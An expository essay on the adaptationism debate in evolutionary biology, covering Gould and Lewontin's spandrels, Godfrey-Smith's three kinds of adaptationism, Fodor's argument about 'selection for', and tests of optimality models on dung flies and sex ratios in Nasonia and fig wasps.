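*Adaptationalist imperatives and panglossian paradigms* (1985) defends the practice on more general grounds. Natural selection is an extremal theory, meaning it predicts that some quantity will be as large or as small as possible, and the chapter argues that any research based on such a theory shares the supposed defects of adaptationism. Optics has a similar rule, that light takes the quickest path. When a ray bends unexpectedly, physicists keep the rule and look for a change in the air or glass it passed through. The British biologist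 John Maynard Smith had made a similar point in 1978. He argued that biologists who test an optimality model are testing their own assumptions about what selection favours and what options the organism has, not whether nature optimises.

This reply conflates two claims. The first is that natural selection happens and can build adaptations. Experiments support that independently, and a mistaken idea about clam shells gives no reason to doubt it. The second is that selection for some advantage explains this shell's zigzag edge. The biologist wanted to establish the second claim, and each failed explanation is some evidence against it.

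Mayr's comparison with homing birds is misleading because the zigzag on the shell may have no advantage at all. The birds do get home, so they must have some way of doing it, and ruling out one way makes the others more likely. Suppose a biologist has four possible adaptive explanations for the zigzag and one non-adaptive one, and starts by giving each a probability of 20 per cent. If tests rule out one adaptive explanation, the non-adaptive one rises to 25 per cent. If they rule out three, it rises to 50 per cent. A biologist who assumes that the zigzag must have an advantage will instead feel certain of the one adaptive explanation left.

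When one adaptive explanation fails, it can be reasonable to try another, but only if the biologist also becomes less confident that the trait is an adaptation. The new explanation's predictions also matter. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that when a prediction fails, scientists usually keep the central theory and change one of the assumptions around it, and that they are often right to do so. He called such a change progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions turn out to be true, and degenerating if it only makes the theory fit facts that were already known.

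Astronomy has an example of each outcome. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 observers found that planet, Neptune, within about one degree of where the astronomers had calculated it would be. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. Einstein's new theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Proposing Vulcan was a reasonable method because it gave observers something to look for, but explaining away every failure to find the planet would have been a mistake.

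Mayr's account of the large albatrosses includes a good replacement explanation. These birds raise a single chick every second year and do not start breeding until they are six to eight years old. This seems to contradict the theory that selection favours leaving more offspring. The ornithologist David Lack proposed that only the most experienced birds manage to raise young in the stormy southern oceans. If so, birds that start early should usually fail, a prediction that could have turned out to be false. Mayr reports that the importance of experience could be shown.

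Wallace's appeal to unnoticed differences in the lives of snails made no such prediction, but the suggestion that eastern bluebirds had too few spare females did. If someone had counted the females and found too few, that would have been progress in Lakatos's sense.

New predictions matter more the longer a biologist searches for an explanation. Suppose a biologist tries up to ten explanations of a trait, all of them wrong, and stops at the first that meets the standard. Each has a 20 per cent chance of fitting the known facts by luck, and the same chance of passing any further test, independently of the others.

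| Standard for accepting an explanation | Chance of accepting a wrong one |
|---|---|
| It fits the known facts | 89% |
| It also passes one new test | 34% |
| It also passes two new tests | 8% |

A biologist who accepts the first adaptive explanation that fits a trait is very likely to find one, even if the trait is not an adaptation.

Pluralists can still object that a search of this kind may compare adaptive explanations only with each other. Mayr's own rule makes this likely. He held that a biologist must first try to explain a trait by selection, and may tentatively attribute it to chance only after all such attempts have failed. He reasoned that a biologist can show that selection would favour a trait, but can probably never prove that chance produced it.

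The rule sets no stopping point, because a biologist can always think of another possible advantage. The two kinds of evidence are also less different than Mayr suggested. Showing that selection would favour a trait does not prove that it spread for that reason, and theories of drift make predictions that researchers can test on many genes at once. Mayr also conceded that virtually all evolutionists had underestimated the importance of chance. If chance is that common, biologists who consider it last will often reach the wrong answer. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* argues instead for the importance of a neutral null model, which describes what biologists would see if selection had played no part.

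### By-products need evidence too

An explanation can also be a just-so story if it calls a trait a by-product. Gould and Lewontin's own explanation for the arms of *Tyrannosaurus* had no measurements to support it. The human chin is another example. *Low internal air space in plants with crassulacean acid metabolism* notes that people often consider it a spandrel because it does not appear to aid survival. But the lack of a known use is weak evidence that a trait is a by-product. The chin may have an undiscovered use, may have had a use in the past, or may have spread by drift.

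A biologist who calls a trait a by-product has to say what it is a by-product of and show how the two are connected. *Consciousness at sea* reports the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd's argument that by-product explanations are not null hypotheses, because they depend on detailed claims about development. They can need more evidence than an adaptive explanation does. Someone who explains the chin as a side effect of a shrinking jaw, for example, has to explain both why the jaw shrank and why a jaw that shrinks in this way leaves a chin.

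*Why did the human brain size evolve?* presents a by-product explanation in enough detail to examine. In its mathematical model, selection directly favours having more mature follicles, the structures in the ovary that release eggs, and large brains and a long childhood evolve as side effects. Larger brains themselves typically increase fitness early in human evolution in the model and slightly reduce it later. The explanation applies to real human ancestors only if their brain growth and follicle number were connected as they are in the model, which researchers can investigate.

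Maynard Smith thought it unfair to say that adaptationists ignored constraints. Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins report his argument that anyone who builds an optimality model has to list the options open to the organism, and that this list describes the organism's constraints. Pluralists can answer that the list itself needs evidence. If a bird's bill is shorter than a model predicts, the modeller can remove longer bills from the list on the grounds that the bird could not grow one. Without evidence from development, that claim is a just-so story about a constraint, used to save an adaptive explanation.

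Mayr went further, claiming that all of Gould and Lewontin's alternatives ultimately rest on selection and are therefore legitimate forms of adaptationism. He wrote that even if selection never favoured the chin, it did act on the two growth fields whose compromise produced it. But Gould and Lewontin's alternatives included drift, which is not selection, and Mayr's account of the chin agrees with theirs.

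Pluralists have little reason to resist the demand for evidence. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider explanations other than adaptation, and considering them properly includes testing them. When there is no evidence for either an adaptive or a by-product explanation of a trait, biologists should say that they do not know why it exists.

### The argument about San Marco

Critics also examined Gould and Lewontin's claim that the triangles in St Mark's were a necessary by-product of setting a dome on arches. Dennett (1995), in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, argued that whether this is true depends on what "spandrel" means. If it means whatever fills the space between the arches and the dome, the builders had to put something there, but they could choose what. If it means a smooth, curved triangle, or pendentive, it was only one of their options, since they could have used squinches,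 which are small arches or niches built across the corners. Dennett acknowledged that the biologist Alasdair Houston had made this point in 1990.

Dennett then argued that the triangles were adaptations. Their smooth surface was ideal for mosaics, and the builders rounded the edges so that the mosaics could continue onto the arches. He thought the church was built in this form mainly to display mosaics. He concluded that spandrels do not threaten adaptationism, because they are either uncommon in nature or the usual raw material of adaptations. But a by-product that later becomes useful did not arise for that use.

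Steadman's *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives* describes a different objection, raised by Robert Mark, a historian of structural engineering. Pendentives carry the weight of the dome to the columns, and the heavy masonry behind them stops the dome from pushing the columns outwards. Steadman adds that Dennett was wrong about squinches, which would have worked only for much smaller domes. The builders therefore had less choice than Dennett thought, but the pendentives had a more important job than Gould and Lewontin had suggested.

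Gould replied in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* that the claim had been about the number and rough shape of the triangles, both of which he said were inevitable.

Very little of the biology depends on who is right about the architecture. Even if every triangular space in San Marco had been designed to hold an image of an evangelist, the sutures in a bird's skull would still show that a useful trait need not have evolved for its present use. The dispute does show that it is hard to establish that a by-product was necessary, because the answer depends on what else could have been built. Likewise, a biologist who calls the chin an inevitable result of a smaller jaw needs to know what other jaws human development could have produced.

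## What the two sides disagree about

Gould and Lewontin agreed with their critics that selection built the eye, and Mayr agreed with them that biologists had underestimated chance. The argument continued partly because people who call natural selection the most important cause in evolution can mean different things. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separated three claims:

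- Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is powerful and acts nearly everywhere, that few constraints limit the variants available to it, and that biologists can largely predict and explain evolution from selection alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism holds that the big question in biology is why organisms look designed and suit their surroundings, and that selection is the answer, however rarely it operates.
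- Methodological adaptationism holds that biologists do best to start by looking for adaptation and good design, whatever they eventually find.

A person can accept any of these claims and reject the others. Dawkins holds the explanatory claim but is willing to grant that drift causes most genetic change. George Williams explained a great deal by selection, yet he called adaptation a "special and onerous" concept that biologists should use only when necessary. He may therefore have accepted the empirical claim and rejected the methodological one. A biologist who thinks constraints are common but hard to detect might still look for adaptations first, because a trait that falls short of the best design may reveal a constraint.

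The improbability of an eye arising by chance supports the adaptationists' explanatory claim, and Traub's success with fleas supports their methodological one. Neither shows how many traits are due to selection.

### Who holds each claim, and what could count against it

Darwin held a moderate form of the empirical claim. *Empirical adaptationism revisited* (Zhang 2022) quotes a version from the biologist Jonathan Losos, who wrote in 2014 that selection is usually the most important mechanism of evolution. Lewontin disagreed with the empirical claim, and complained in 1997 that Dawkins wrote only about selection, although fifty years of work in evolutionary genetics had increasingly emphasized other causes.

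Godfrey-Smith suggested testing the empirical claim by comparing models of similar complexity. One model might describe the selection on a trait in detail and ignore everything else, while another used the same number of variables to describe drift or development. If the models based on selection fitted the data better for most traits, the empirical claim would be right. Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober had already proposed counting how often a model that contains only selection predicts a trait accurately. Biologists can also test the claim by comparing species. A dolphin is more closely related to a cow than to a shark but is shaped like a shark, so its way of life predicts its shape better than its ancestry does, though its ancestry better predicts that it has lungs.

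Dawkins defended the explanatory claim in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), where he wrote that theories of non-adaptive change may matter, but "only in the boring parts of evolution". Kimura often heard that his neutral theory was unimportant because neutral genes have nothing to do with adaptation, and he replied that "what is important in science is to find the truth".

Research can show whether selection produces apparent design and whether it needs other causes, such as the divided populations Wright thought necessary, but it can't show that eyes are a more important subject than toenails. Godfrey-Smith accepts that apparent design has a special place in human thought, because Darwin's explanation of it removed a strong reason to believe in a designer. He thinks this is about what biology means to people, and doesn't give selection any more influence in evolution.

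Dawkins and Dennett sometimes went beyond the explanatory claim. Dennett wrote that biologists puzzled by an apparently bad design had "time and again" found they had underestimated Mother Nature. This suggests that many puzzling traits will turn out to be adaptations, which is a version of the empirical claim. Evidence of drift and constraint counts against that version, but not against the explanatory claim. For this reason Godfrey-Smith thought Lewontin's exasperation with Dawkins was partly justified.

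Mayr defended the methodological claim by pointing to the discoveries it had led to. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd criticizes it, arguing that biologists who start by asking what a trait is for become worse at weighing the evidence for other causes. She thinks they should ask instead which evolutionary factors account for the trait's form and distribution. Lewontin suggested that looking for adaptations had once been useful but had since become an obstacle.

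The most direct evidence about a method is its record on similar problems. Success in explaining how animals search for food does not show that the same method will explain the pattern on a shell, especially if biologists chose to study feeding because they expected to find adaptations there. Dennett went further than Mayr and called adaptationist thinking "not optional" in biology. Godfrey-Smith was wary of such declarations. In 1790 Immanuel Kant declared it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by natural laws, and Darwin published the *Origin* 69 years later.

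### Whether anyone can test the empirical claim

A biologist who calls selection the most important cause of a trait has to compare its contribution with those of other causes. Zhang argues that this comparison is often impossible because the causes act jointly.

Suppose each copy of a gene has two effects, one that raises fitness by 3 per cent and another that lowers it by 1 per cent. The harmful effect can spread through the whole population along with the helpful one. By Kimura's formula, a new mutation with both effects has a 3.9 per cent chance of fixation in a population of 10,000. The chance would be practically zero if the mutation had only the harmful effect, and 0.005 per cent if selection did not act on it. Removing either the link between the effects or the selection removes nearly all of the 3.9 per cent, so it can't sensibly be divided into a part due to each.

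Zhang gives another example in which a population contains three variants of a trait, and drift happens to eliminate the best one while it is still rare. The second best then spreads, because selection favors it over the worst and drift has already removed the best. More accurate measurements would not show which cause was more important, because selection and drift did different things and the outcome depended on both.

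Biologists can still compare causes when explaining a particular difference. If two populations experience the same selection, but the gene has both effects in only one of them, the link between the effects explains why the harmful trait spread only there. For another pair of populations, a difference in selection might be the explanation. Such answers are useful, but they do not provide a ranking of causes for life as a whole.

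An adaptationist might avoid the problem by making the stronger claim that selection is the only important cause of most traits. A biologist could then test this by counting the traits to which other causes made a noticeable difference. Zhang sees two difficulties with this count.

The traits evolved over very different lengths of time. In a laboratory experiment that began in 1988, one population of the bacterium *E. coli* had by 2003 evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. The coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, may have been adapting its eyes to dim blue light for 200 million years, so it is not obvious that each trait should count as one case. Giving more weight to longer periods would help only if selection were equally influential throughout them, and nobody knows whether it was.

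Biologists also have no list of all traits from which to draw a fair sample. They can disagree about whether the eyes of different species are one trait or many, and they cannot sample features that nobody has yet distinguished. A sample of traits they have already studied would partly reflect their own interests. Lewontin similarly wrote in The New York Review of Books that most evolutionary biologists choose natural populations in which they believe they can tell how selection operates.

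Zhang also lacks a fair sample, and so can show that joint causes occur in many kinds of organism but not that they are typical. Zhang accepts this and treats it as another reason for doubt, because if nobody can estimate how common the awkward cases are, nobody can refute the empirical claim either.

None of this affects narrower claims, such as Allen's rule that warm-blooded animals in colder climates tend to have shorter ears, tails and bills. The rule concerns specific traits, and there is reason to expect it because short extremities lose less heat. Biologists can find out where it holds without knowing anything about bacteria. An adaptationist can therefore give up the claim about life as a whole and keep many claims about particular kinds of trait.

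### Available and unavailable variants

In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick (2026) accepts that the three claims are logically independent. But she argues that nobody can justify a bold version of the empirical or methodological claim without first assuming that adaptation is biology's big question.

Her argument rests on an ambiguity in the question of why an animal has a trait. The question can mean why the animal has this trait rather than another variant that arose in the population, or why it lacks a variant that never arose.

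Selection can explain why bats have long finger bones. Their ancestors presumably varied in finger length, and longer fingers could support a larger wing. But selection cannot explain why bats do not have wings on their backs and a free pair of arms. As far as anyone knows, no ancestor of bats was ever born with a working third pair of limbs, so selection could not have favoured or eliminated the trait. A biologist would study how limbs form in the embryo to explain its absence.

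Novick uses this distinction to present adaptationists with a dilemma. If they claim only that selection explains why long-fingered bats replaced short-fingered ones, biologists who emphasise constraints can agree. If they claim that this is all there is to explain about the wing, they are treating the question of selection among available variants as the only one that matters. Novick considers this a judgement about importance that no observation of bats could establish.

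Novick makes a similar argument about method. Looking for adaptations first may be a good way to find adaptations, but it is the best way to begin studying evolution only if adaptations are what biologists most want to find. She sees this assumption in Mayr's claim that Gould and Lewontin's alternatives were forms of adaptationism. She thinks Mayr was interested in the growth of a jaw only for what it could teach him about selection, while Gould and Lewontin thought it worth explaining for its own sake.

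Novick admits that her argument may look like a dispute about a word. She calls a view adaptationist only if it is strong enough to rule out its traditional rivals, such as the view that development largely determines the forms of animals. She argues that this definition makes the best sense of what the two sides were fighting about.

But the empirical claim can meet her standard without any judgement about importance. Godfrey-Smith's version includes the idea that few constraints limit variation. If that were true, there would be few unavailable variants to ask about, and biologists who explain form mainly by constraints would be wrong. Breeders can test the idea one trait at a time, by selecting in a direction that no wild population has taken and seeing whether the animals respond. It may be true of the length of a bat's fingers but not of the number of its limbs. Novick objects to a related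 view, that evolution tends to produce well-designed organisms, because that view considers constraints only when they prevent a good design. This objection does not apply to a claim about which variants arise.

In *Functionalism and structuralism in biology*, Boucher (2025) raises another objection to an earlier book by Novick. Function might matter more than development in most areas of biology, even if development matters more in some, and that would still be a general claim about nature. Palaeontologists argue this way about whether species usually change gradually or in bursts, and neither side needs every species to fit. The claim about function faces Zhang's problems with counting. Boucher does agree with Novick that the preference for functional explanations has often been more of an attitude than a belief, since the creationist Georges Cuvier and the evolutionist Theodosius Dobzhansky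 both had it.

Novick's argument works better against the methodological claim, because the value of a method does depend on its purpose. It also exposes a common mistake in adaptive explanations, in which a biologist shows why one variant replaced another and then writes as if this explained everything about the trait's form.

### How closely one looks

Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins think some of the disagreement arises because biologists study evolution at different scales. They use a picture that goes back to Wright, of a landscape in which each place represents a possible kind of organism and the height of the ground represents that organism's fitness. Selection tends to move populations uphill.

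How important selection seems depends on the scale considered. Across the full range of possible ways to live, living things have tried only a tiny fraction, and history and development have greatly influenced which ones. Within a small part of that range, populations tend to be near a local peak in fitness, and selection seems to dominate. At the scale of individual births and deaths, chance and the rules of inheritance are prominent.

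One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects people against malaria. When two people with one copy have children, on average half of the children also inherit one copy, a quarter inherit none, and a quarter inherit two and have sickle-cell anaemia. Inheritance therefore keeps undoing the adaptation from one generation to the next.

Over a longer period, the spread of the variant is clearly a response to malaria, and a better one may evolve. An error in recombination, the process by which chromosomes exchange pieces, could put the normal and sickle-cell versions on the same chromosome, so that parents would pass on both together. Some African populations already have another variant, called C, which protects people with two copies without causing harmful sickling. Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins report that it has stayed rare because it lowers fitness when a person inherits it with either common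 version. Over the longest period, a biologist might ask why humans lack an immune system that makes malaria harmless, and part of the answer is that the parasite keeps evolving too.

Two biologists who work at different scales may therefore disagree about how important selection is without disagreeing about any fact. Biologists who work at the middle scale also take for granted which part of the landscape a population is in, which is the subject of Novick's question about unavailable variants. But scale does not explain the whole dispute. Biologists who look at the same few hills can still disagree about how near the top populations usually are, and about how far they could zoom in or out before selection stopped being the main influence.

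### Which property selection favoured

These disputes all assume that when selection spreads a trait, there is a fact about which of the trait's effects caused selection to favor it, because without such facts there would be no adaptations.

Sober illustrated the idea with a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of several sizes, with a different colour for each size. Shelves across the tube have holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. There was selection *of* green balls, because they got through, but selection *for* small ones, because their size let them through. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, likewise defines selection for a trait as occurring when having the trait causes organisms in a population to reproduce more successfully.

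A frog is a harder case. It snaps at flies, but also at other small, dark things that move. If every small, dark, moving thing in the ponds where this habit evolved was a fly, frogs that snapped at flies also snapped at anything small, dark and moving. It is then unclear which of the two selection favoured.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini made such cases the basis of an attack on the theory of natural selection in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They did not doubt that living species descended from common ancestors. Sober reconstructs their main argument roughly as follows:

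1. If selection favoured one of two linked traits and not the other, then the favoured trait would have spread even without the other, and the other would not have spread alone.
2. That can be true only if something with a mind did the selecting, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait is helpful depends on the species and its circumstances.
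5. Therefore selection never favours one of two linked traits and not the other.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini protested that critics had misunderstood them. They wrote that they "wouldn't be caught dead" denying that there is a fact about which trait causes fitness, or that scientists can discover it. They objected that the theory of natural selection does not distinguish the trait that causes fitness from the traits that accompany it. In the wild, there is no breeder whom people could ask which trait he wanted.

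Sober agreed that selection has no mind but denied that it needs one to select for only one of two traits that occur together. The holes in the toy sort balls by size and not by colour, also without a mind. In Sober's view, if one trait causes reproductive success and the other does not, that is enough to establish that there was selection for the first.

He also thought the argument against laws was poor. The gravitational force on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and every other body, yet there is still a law of gravity. Biology has general rules of this kind, such as Fisher's rule for the balance of the sexes. Suppose that 60 males and 40 females produce 120 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so the males average two young each and the females three. If mating is random and sons take as many resources to raise as daughters, parents who produce daughters will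 tend to have more grandchildren. Selection will then favour producing daughters in any species that meets these conditions.

Experiments can often separate linked properties. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Researchers could muffle the noise without affecting the pumping, or stop the pumping but keep the noise, and see which animals survived. Geneticists can similarly disable each of two linked genes in turn, then both. Harnad (2009), in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, gives the example of a fox that is both fast and smooth-tailed, and calls it perfectly normal science to find out which trait helps the fox.

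Fodor answered that the mechanics of Sober's toy show which property mattered, but the theory of natural selection does not. He was right that the theory alone cannot identify which of a fox's properties was useful, but astronomers do not fault Newton's theory of gravity for not giving the mass of Mars. Fodor's point is better taken as a warning about adaptive explanations. A biologist can know that selection spread a trait without knowing which of its effects was favoured, and an explanation that names an effect without testing it is a just-so story.

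Experiments would settle part of the question about the frog. Snapping benefits the frog because it catches food, so a frog that caught only lead pellets would starve, while one that caught nourishing beetles would do well without any flies. But movement triggers the snap, and a frog that never snapped at motionless food would starve even if surrounded by it.

These experiments would show what helps frogs now. Conclusions about their ancestors also require assuming that the same causes operated then. This assumption is safe for the pumping of the heart, but much less so for a trait whose benefit depended on predators or prey that have since disappeared.

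Even perfect knowledge of the past might not settle the rest of the disagreement. Suppose an ancestral frog that snapped only at flies lived beside one that snapped at anything small, dark and moving. If flies were the only such things in the pond, both frogs would have caught the same meals. Unless they differed in some other way, selection could not have favoured either, and if one type replaced the other, it did so by chance. An experiment with pellets could show that the choosy frog would have done better in a different pond, but not that it did better in this one. As Harnad notes, linked traits evolve together until one becomes a disadvantage. Learning can leave a similar ambiguity. An animal rewarded for choosing green triangles may be responding to the colour or the shape, and a neural network may have learned either of two goals that its training never separated.

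The blog post *more on the fodor and piatelli palmerini thing* concludes that there is no selection for anything, only selection. That goes too far, because pumping blood made a difference to the survival of every animal with a heart, while the sound of the heartbeat did not. Doubt about which property was selected for is justified only when the properties never occurred separately in a way that affected an ancestor's survival or reproduction. Selection favoured frogs that caught the flies around them. To explain why frogs also snap at pellets, a biologist would have to look at how their eyes and nerves work, and at which other kinds of frog ever existed.

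## Can an optimality model fail a test?

An adaptive explanation is easier to test if it predicts a quantity. It is easy to suggest why male dung flies mate, but harder to explain why they mate for about 36 minutes rather than five minutes or two hours. In 1978 the biologist Geoffrey Parker tried to explain this duration with an optimality model, which predicts that a trait will match the best option in a stated set, judged by a stated measure of success.

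### Parker's dung flies

Male dung flies compete for females on fresh cowpats. After mating, a male guards the female for a while and then leaves to find another. Parker found that guarding is worthwhile because the last male to mate fathers most of the young. He showed this by irradiating some males, whose sperm could still fertilise eggs, although the eggs did not develop. Sober (2000) reports in *Philosophy of Biology* that about 80 per cent of a female's eggs developed when she mated with an irradiated male and then a normal one, but only about 20 per cent developed when the order was reversed.

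The options in Parker's model were the lengths of time a male could spend mating. The currency, the quantity a model assumes is maximised, was eggs fertilised per minute. Parker measured the limits on what a male could achieve. Males spent an average of 156 minutes searching and guarding for each mating. A longer mating fertilised more eggs, but each extra minute added fewer than the one before, and it took about 100 minutes to fertilise them all.

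If g(c) is the proportion of eggs that a male fertilises in c minutes of mating, his rate of success is g(c)/(156 + c). He should stop when another minute of mating would add fewer eggs than he gets in an average minute of the whole cycle. Parker calculated that this happens after 41 minutes. The observed average was about 36 minutes, though Sober also gives it as 35.

Whether a five-minute error is large depends on how much a male loses by stopping early. Suppose that g(c) = 1 − e^(−0.0636c), a curve invented for illustration that makes 41 minutes the best time. A male who mated for five minutes would do only 36 per cent as well as one who mated for 41, while a male who mated for two hours would do 77 per cent as well, and one who mated for 36 minutes 99.5 per cent as well. Selection would strongly oppose very short or very long matings but would barely favour 41 minutes over 36. The model's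 small error is therefore excusable, but many slightly different models would fit about equally well.

Sober doubts the model for a different reason. Parker treated the 156 minutes of searching and guarding as fixed while mating time evolved, but the three times may have evolved together. Several combinations might then have been equally good, and chance could have decided which one evolved.

### Hamilton's sex ratios

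Biologists can test models of sex ratios harder, because one formula predicts different ratios in different circumstances. Fisher's argument that selection favours equal numbers of sons and daughters depends on males competing for mates across the whole population. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton worked out the ratio selection should favour when males compete only with those born beside them. The standard example is *Nasonia vitripennis*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Its males cannot fly, so they mate with the females where they emerge, and the females then leave to lay eggs elsewhere.

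Suppose that n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one patch. One of them produces a fraction x of sons, and each of the others produces a fraction r. If we count each clutch as 1, the patch contains S = x + (n − 1)r sons and n − S daughters. The first mother has 1 − x daughters of her own. Her sons make up x/S of the males, so they father the young of x(n − S)/S females. Her total success is

W = (1 − x) + x(n − S)/S = 1 − 2x + nx/S.

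As x increases, W changes at the rate −2 + n(n − 1)r/S². The stable value of r is the one at which a mother who already does the same as the others cannot gain by changing. Setting x = r makes S equal to nr, and the rate is then zero when

r = (n − 1)/(2n).

Two mothers with 20 eggs each should therefore produce five sons and 15 daughters, the kind of sex ratio Hamilton called unbeatable. The patch then contains ten sons and 30 daughters, and each mother scores 15 for her daughters and 15 for the females her sons mate with. If one mother switches to ten sons, her score falls from 30 to 26.7, because her sons mostly take matings from each other. If she switches to two sons, it falls to 27.4, because the other mother's sons get most of the matings.

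Hamilton's result needs a correction for wasps, because their sons develop from unfertilised eggs and have no father. When a female mates with her brother, her daughters inherit some of her genes through him as well as from her, so daughters become more valuable to her than sons. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, multiply Hamilton's result by (1 + F)/(1 + 2F), where F measures how inbred the population is. If every patch has n mothers, F is 1/(4n − 3), and the best fraction of sons becomes (n − 1)(2n − 1)/[n(4n − 1)].

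| Mothers in the patch | Best fraction of sons, original formula | Best fraction of sons, corrected for wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.438 | 0.423 |

A result of zero means that a lone mother should produce just enough sons to mate with all her daughters. The formula does not specify how many sons that is, so it makes no exact prediction for her.

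The same reasoning applies when mothers lay different numbers of eggs. Suppose one female has left four sons and 36 daughters in a fly pupa, and a second female then lays in it. If the second female adds only four eggs, they should all be sons, since these will get half of the matings with the 36 daughters already there. If she adds 40, nine should be sons. These numbers, which leave out the correction for inbreeding, would be hard to guess without the model.

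### What the wasps do

*Nasonia* females generally change their sex ratios in the direction Hamilton predicted. John Werren's experiments in the early 1980s showed that females produce few sons when they lay alone and a larger share when they lay with others. He also found that a second female produces more sons when she adds only a few eggs to a large brood.

Females differ in ways that the averages don't show. In 1991, Steven Orzack, E. D. Parker and Julie Gladstone used genetic markers to identify the offspring of individual females in groups of up to 12. They compared strains, each descended from a single female from the same wild population. Females of some strains produced more sons as the group grew, while females of others hardly responded. At least some females were therefore not following the best strategy, even if the average was close to it. In *The quantitative genetic basis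 of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis* (2011), Pannebakker, Watt and colleagues linked differences in sex ratio to a region of one chromosome and more weakly to three others, so selection had evidently not eliminated genetic variation in this trait.

Some predictions have failed outright. One was that a female who mates with her brother should produce more daughters than one who mates with an unrelated male. Shuker, Reece and colleagues (2004), in *Sib-mating does not lead to facultative sex ratio adjustment*, found that *Nasonia* females do not make this adjustment. Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues, in *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*, used genetic markers to work out which females had laid which eggs in the wild. The sex ratio of a female's offspring in a fly pupa depended on how many eggs she laid there compared with other females. The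 number of females in the whole patch had no direct effect, although this number is the n in Hamilton's formula.

*Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition* (Shuker, Pen and colleagues, 2005) tested a new prediction, with more success, about two females that lay in different pupae at different times. The first female's sons emerge early and can wait for the second female's daughters, but her own daughters have mostly left by the time the second female's sons emerge. The researchers measured this advantage using wasps with different eye colours. Compared with males born in the same pupa as a female, early males from the other pupa were about 76 per cent as successful at mating with her, and late males only 19 per cent. The model predicted that a female laying in a fresh pupa would produce a larger share of sons if another female had already used the pupa beside it, and the wasps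 did so. However, a later study, *Sex ratios under asymmetrical local mate competition* (2006), did not always find the amounts the theory predicted.

A *Nasonia* female can also produce more sons for a reason unrelated to Hamilton's theory. Since unfertilised eggs become males, a female who runs short of sperm will have more sons whether or not they are useful to her. Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues (2022) describe this effect in *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp*.

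### Too few sons in figs

Biologists have often cited fig wasps as some of the best evidence for Hamilton's theory. One or more females crawl into a fig, lay their eggs and usually die there, so researchers can count the mothers. The sons mate inside the fig before the daughters leave. Greeff and Kjellberg compared the theory with 36 sets of data from 25 species. Of the 33 sets that included figs with two mothers, only two had a lower share of sons in those figs than in figs with one mother.

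But the share of sons did not rise as much as the corrected formula predicts. It was on average 1.5 percentage points too low in figs with two mothers and 4.3 points too low in figs with three. These errors are small, but 17 of the 20 species with data on three mothers deviated in the same direction, which would be unlikely if inaccurate counting were the only cause. No species satisfied both the formula's predictions and its assumptions.

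A much simpler habit can produce most of the pattern, without any female counting the others or changing her behaviour because of them. Fig wasps tend to lay mostly sons first and mostly daughters afterwards. If a fig has room for 100 eggs, and every female lays ten sons and then as many daughters as she can, a lone mother produces 10 per cent sons. Two mothers have room for 50 eggs each, so 20 per cent of their young are sons, close to the predicted 21.4 per cent. Four mothers produce 40 per cent sons, compared with a predicted 35 per cent.

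Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, concluded from experiments that interference between mothers caused the rise in the share of sons. Interference cannot be the whole explanation for every species, because Greeff and Kjellberg list 13 in which each mother produced more sons when she shared a fig, and running out of room would not cause that. The habit of laying sons first may also be an adaptation, since it works well in many situations. The data do not support the claim that selection gave these wasps the ability to calculate Hamilton's formula from the number of mothers in the fig.

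Selection on the exact number of sons is weak near the optimum. Greeff and Kjellberg calculated that in a population where other females produce equal numbers of sons and daughters, a lone mother who produces only 10 per cent sons increases her fitness by 80 per cent. But when two mothers lay 210 eggs each and one produces the ideal 45 sons, the other achieves at least 99.9 per cent of her maximum fitness with anything from 42 to 48 sons. Such a small difference could still matter in a large population over many generations if conditions stayed constant, but they rarely do. For example, the best number of sons changes if the other mother lays fewer eggs.

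*Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* describes research on sex ratios as one of the most successful areas of evolutionary biology. This is fair for the direction of changes in sex ratio, which the theory predicts for many kinds of animal. The exact ratios are a harder test, which Hamilton's formula has often failed.

### Choosing a currency to fit

A model can also fit because its author chose the currency to match the behaviour. If a fly mates for 36 minutes, it maximises −(c − 36)², where c is the mating time in minutes, because that expression is greatest when c is 36. Nobody would propose this as an explanation, but a biologist who can combine food, safety and time in any proportions may produce something similar without noticing. In *Quantitative Ethology* (1981), David McFarland and Alasdair Houston discussed the problem of working backwards from behaviour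 to the quantity it maximises, which they called inverse optimality. A biologist can almost always find such a quantity, so finding one is not evidence that selection favoured it.

In *Evolution as Explanation*, Kim (2022) finds this problem in neuroscience. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the senses encode information efficiently, and at first he emphasised compression, which removes repetition. Decades later he decided that repetition was important, but he still credited natural selection with the result. Kim accepts that Barlow was right to change his account of the nervous system. But researchers can then credit selection whichever result they find, as with the bluebirds. Kim argues that the general claim that nervous systems optimise something is unfalsifiable, because a researcher can always say that nobody has found the right quantity yet. He adds that historical explanations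 have the same weakness, since any feature can be the result of some earlier event.

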